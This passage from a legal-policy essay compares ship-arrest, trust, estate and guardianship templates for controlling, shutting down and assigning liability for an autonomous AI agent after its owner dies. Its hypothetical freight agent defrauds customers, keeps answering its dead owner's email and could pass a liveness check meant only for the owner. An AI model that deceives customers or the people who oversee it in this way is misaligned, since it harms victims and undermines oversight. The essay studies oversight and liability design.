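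The estate is the weakest template on the first night because there may be nobody in charge. The Maine Legislature's *Special administrator; appointment* lets any interested person ask the register, a probate court official, to appoint a special administrator informally when the estate needs protection before a general representative takes office. New Mexico lets a court make the appointment without notice in an emergency, according to FindLaw's *Special administrator; appointment*. But the customer first has to learn that the owner is dead, and the agent might still be answering the owner's email.

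*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that an agent's credentials lapse if it goes too long without contact with its owner, which would have made the problem smaller. With a limit of one week, the freight agent's credentials would have lapsed two weeks before the customer noticed anything, and it would have lost access to systems that check them. The check for contact would have to be one that only the owner could answer, since an agent that handles its owner's messages could otherwise answer it after the owner had died.

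### Deletion and objections

Deleting the agent in the first weeks would be a mistake under any template, because its records are the best evidence of who lost the $3.0 million. After that, whether it can be deleted depends on who holds it. If the agent were treated like an arrested ship, the customers would have to ask the court for a sale, and the buyer could then delete it. A trustee would need authority from the deed or a court to delete it, and a guardian would need a hearing.

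A personal representative has more freedom. Utah Code's *Transactions authorized for personal representatives* permits the representative to sell or abandon property and to demolish buildings, as long as this is reasonable and benefits the people interested in the estate. It would probably be reasonable to delete a worthless agent after the creditors have copied its records, but not one that a buyer would pay for.

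The right to object also varies. Under the ship template, the owner's representative can contest the arrest, as can anyone else who claims an interest in the account. The estate template lets more people object. Under Washington's *RCW 11.48.025*, a court order for continuing a business must state to what extent the representative may take on debt and for how long. Any interested person with good cause can then make the representative justify keeping that authority. The defrauded customers would qualify as creditors if the estate is liable for the fraud.

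Other customers may have made no improper payments but still need the agent to arrange collection of cargo that is halfway across the Atlantic. They have little say in any of these proceedings unless someone has broken a contract with them. A purpose trust could help them if its purpose were to provide a reliable booking service, because the enforcer could then require the trustee to carry out that purpose.

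The answers to the four questions are therefore:

| Question | Ship | Trust | Estate | Guardianship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Owner's successors, then a court's custodian after arrest | Trustee | Personal representative | Guardian, within the powers the court grants |
| Shutdown: first night | Cloud host, with a court order the next day | Trustee or cloud host | Cloud host, then a special administrator | Guardian or cloud host |
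| Shutdown: deletion | Buyer, after a court sale | Trustee, if the deed or a court allows it | Representative, if it benefits heirs and creditors | Nobody without a hearing |
| Liability | Agent's account, with customers first | Trust property, in equal proportions | Everything the owner left, in equal proportions | Agent's own property, in equal proportions |
| Protection of interests | Claimants and owner, who can go to court themselves | Stated purpose, through the enforcer | Heirs and creditors, who can challenge the representative | Agent, through the guardian or a guardian ad litem |

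A regulator could stop the agent under any of them if a statute gave it the power.

### Combining the templates

A legislature could combine rules from several columns, using the ship's lien to pay the customers, a trust's enforcer to speak for people who depend on the service, and the estate's four-month limit on continuing a business.

In the freight example, the court would freeze the account on the second day and appoint a custodian. The custodian would stop new bookings and let the agent finish existing ones, with a person checking each payment. The enforcer, paid from the account, could go to court if the custodian abandoned cargo in transit. After four months the custodian would have to sell the business or close it, unless the court allowed more time.

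Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the sale price, which the payouts above exclude. Suppose the business would fetch $0.1 million immediately or $0.5 million after an orderly four months, and supervised operation loses $50,000 a month. An immediate sale would bring the customers' payout to $2.0 million. Waiting would cost $0.2 million but raise the payout to $2.2 million. If no better buyer appeared and the price stayed at $0.1 million, the customers would receive $1.8 million. The deadline limits that loss, which could otherwise grow every month. For a failing business, this is probably the best combination of the templates.

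*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a different combination that changes over time. At first, a sponsor (the agent's creator or operator) would bear full liability. As the market matured, insurance and a stake of cryptocurrency posted as collateral would gradually take over from the sponsor. One reason for the change is that liable sponsors would tightly control their agents, limiting what the agents could do.

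In the freight example, tighter control would have been welcome. The transition would also end the customers' claim on the owner's other assets, which is worthwhile only if the insurance and the stake are large enough to replace that claim. If the agent had posted a $1.0 million stake on top of its account, the customers would recover $2.9 million of their $3.0 million under the ship template. A stake of $50,000 would add less than two cents on the dollar. A legislature could keep sponsor liability and use insurance and stakes to cover sponsors who die or run out of money.

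### Giving the agent to whoever captures it

The example would be harder if nobody could discover who had owned the agent. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that property law can supply a new owner. If the software is on a server that only one person or company uses, it would go to that user under the doctrine of accession, which can extend ownership of a thing to what is connected with it. If the software is in the cloud, it would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. If capturing an agent costs more than the agent is worth, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

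Fagan is particularly concerned about tax. An ownerless agent that pays no tax can undercut human workers and businesses that do, and owners might hide their connection to an agent to get that advantage. Giving the agent to a new owner means that someone is again liable for tax and has a reason to maintain the software.

How much the defrauded customers recover depends on whether the captor takes on the agent's debts. If the captor took the account without the debts, it would gain $2.0 million and the customers would get nothing. If it took on the debts too, it would accept $3.4 million in claims for $2.0 million, so nobody would capture the agent. Under the ship template, a compromise is possible: the captor would hand the account to a court, which would pay the captor a bounty and pay the customers from the rest. With a bounty of $0.1 million, the customers would recover $1.8 million, or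 60 cents on the dollar.

A race for decrypted access could also encourage people to break into agents that have owners and then claim they found no trace of one. A waiting period after a public notice would give an owner or an executor a chance to respond.

### Creditors who want a sale and a fiduciary who must preserve

The freight customers want the agent sold so that they can be paid. A trustee whose purpose is to maintain the agent, or a guardian acting for its benefit, wants to preserve it. In the example, the creditors would mostly prevail, because claims against the trust or the agent already exceed the money in the account, leaving nothing to pay for servers. The trustee or guardian could preserve the agent only if someone else provided the money.

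A settlement is easier with software than with a ship because software can be copied. The court could sell the business, including its name, contracts and a working copy of the agent, while the fiduciary kept another copy in storage. The stored copy would not compete with the buyer as long as it never ran. The buyer might still pay less if the fiduciary could restart it later, so the order would have to forbid restarting it without the court's permission.

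It is less clear what the stored copy would need to contain. Arbel and colleagues point out that a promise to preserve an AI system reassures the system only if what is preserved shares its goals, and that the model's weights alone may not be enough. So a guardian who kept the weights and gave the buyer the memory might be giving the agent away, whereas a trustee could settle what to keep by reading the deed.

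Selling the agent can also be unsafe. Under OpenJurist's *46 USC 31326*, the buyer at a court sale takes a ship free of old claims. That is reasonable for a ship, because one that has been in a collision is not especially likely to cause another under a new crew. But the freight agent might go on defrauding customers for its new owner. The court should have someone find and correct the cause before the sale, even though this would delay payment. It should also check the buyer, because a relative who knew about the fraud could acquire the agent cheaply and free of its debts.

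Guardianship adds a conflict over the money in the account. A loyal guardian might defend the agent against the customers' lawsuit and use that money to pay the lawyers. If the defence cost $0.3 million and were paid first, the customers and the host would receive 47 cents on the dollar instead of 56. Human wards have the same right to a defence, but customers might reasonably ask why money they could otherwise recover should pay to defend a booking program.

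The worst conflict of interest would arise if the agent itself administered the estate. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone naming an AI system trained on their personal data as the sole executor of their will, with authority to settle disputes between relatives. They think its competence and faithfulness to the dead person's values matter more than whether it is conscious. Those tests are sensible for dividing up belongings, but they would not be enough if the freight agent were the executor. It would be deciding whether to admit claims for its own fraud, so an independent person would have to make that decision instead, however competent the agent was.

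### A register, an identifiable agent and enough money

All of these arrangements need a way to connect the agent to a person or an account. Without a register, the customers might not learn that the owner had died, which bank held the money, or whether a trust existed. Arbel and colleagues propose a national register for what they call A-corps, companies that AI agents run and identifiable people own. It would list each company's owners and the public keys that let a stranger check an agent's digital signature. An action without the company's digital certificate would not legally count as the company's.

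The register could also show what each agent was allowed to do. One might be allowed to read emails but not send money, and another to make purchases of up to $100. If the freight agent's entry had forbidden it to hold more than $200,000 in advance payments, customers or their banks might have noticed the problem long before the losses reached $3.0 million. But under the rule on certificates, a customer who dealt with an uncertified copy, perhaps without knowing how to check, might have no claim against the company's money.

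The second requirement is that a court can tell the agent apart from others. This is hard if the freight agent sends out hundreds of smaller agents to compare prices, some of which run on other companies' models and last only a few minutes. A lien on a named account mostly avoids the problem, but a guardian has to know which of these agents is the ward.

Leibo and colleagues describe one alternative, in which an agent's identity comes from its relationships: which organisation it belongs to, who supervises it and which agents it works with. One agent's misconduct would then have consequences for others in its network. An agent that had agreed to supervise the freight agent might face restrictions for missing the fraud, and the organisation would lose some of its reputation. This could improve monitoring, but it would not compensate the customers unless the organisation were also liable.

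None of the templates pays the customers much without a solvent fund or an insurer. If the account held $150,000, the ship template would leave $50,000 after the costs of custody, which would give the customers less than two cents on the dollar. The estate template would pay them about 21 cents, because the owner's other $1.0 million would still be available. With $3.0 million of insurance that covered their claims, the customers would recover everything under any of the templates, but liability policies often exclude deliberate fraud. A compulsory insurance law would therefore have to require insurers to pay victims even when the agent had apparently cheated them on purpose.
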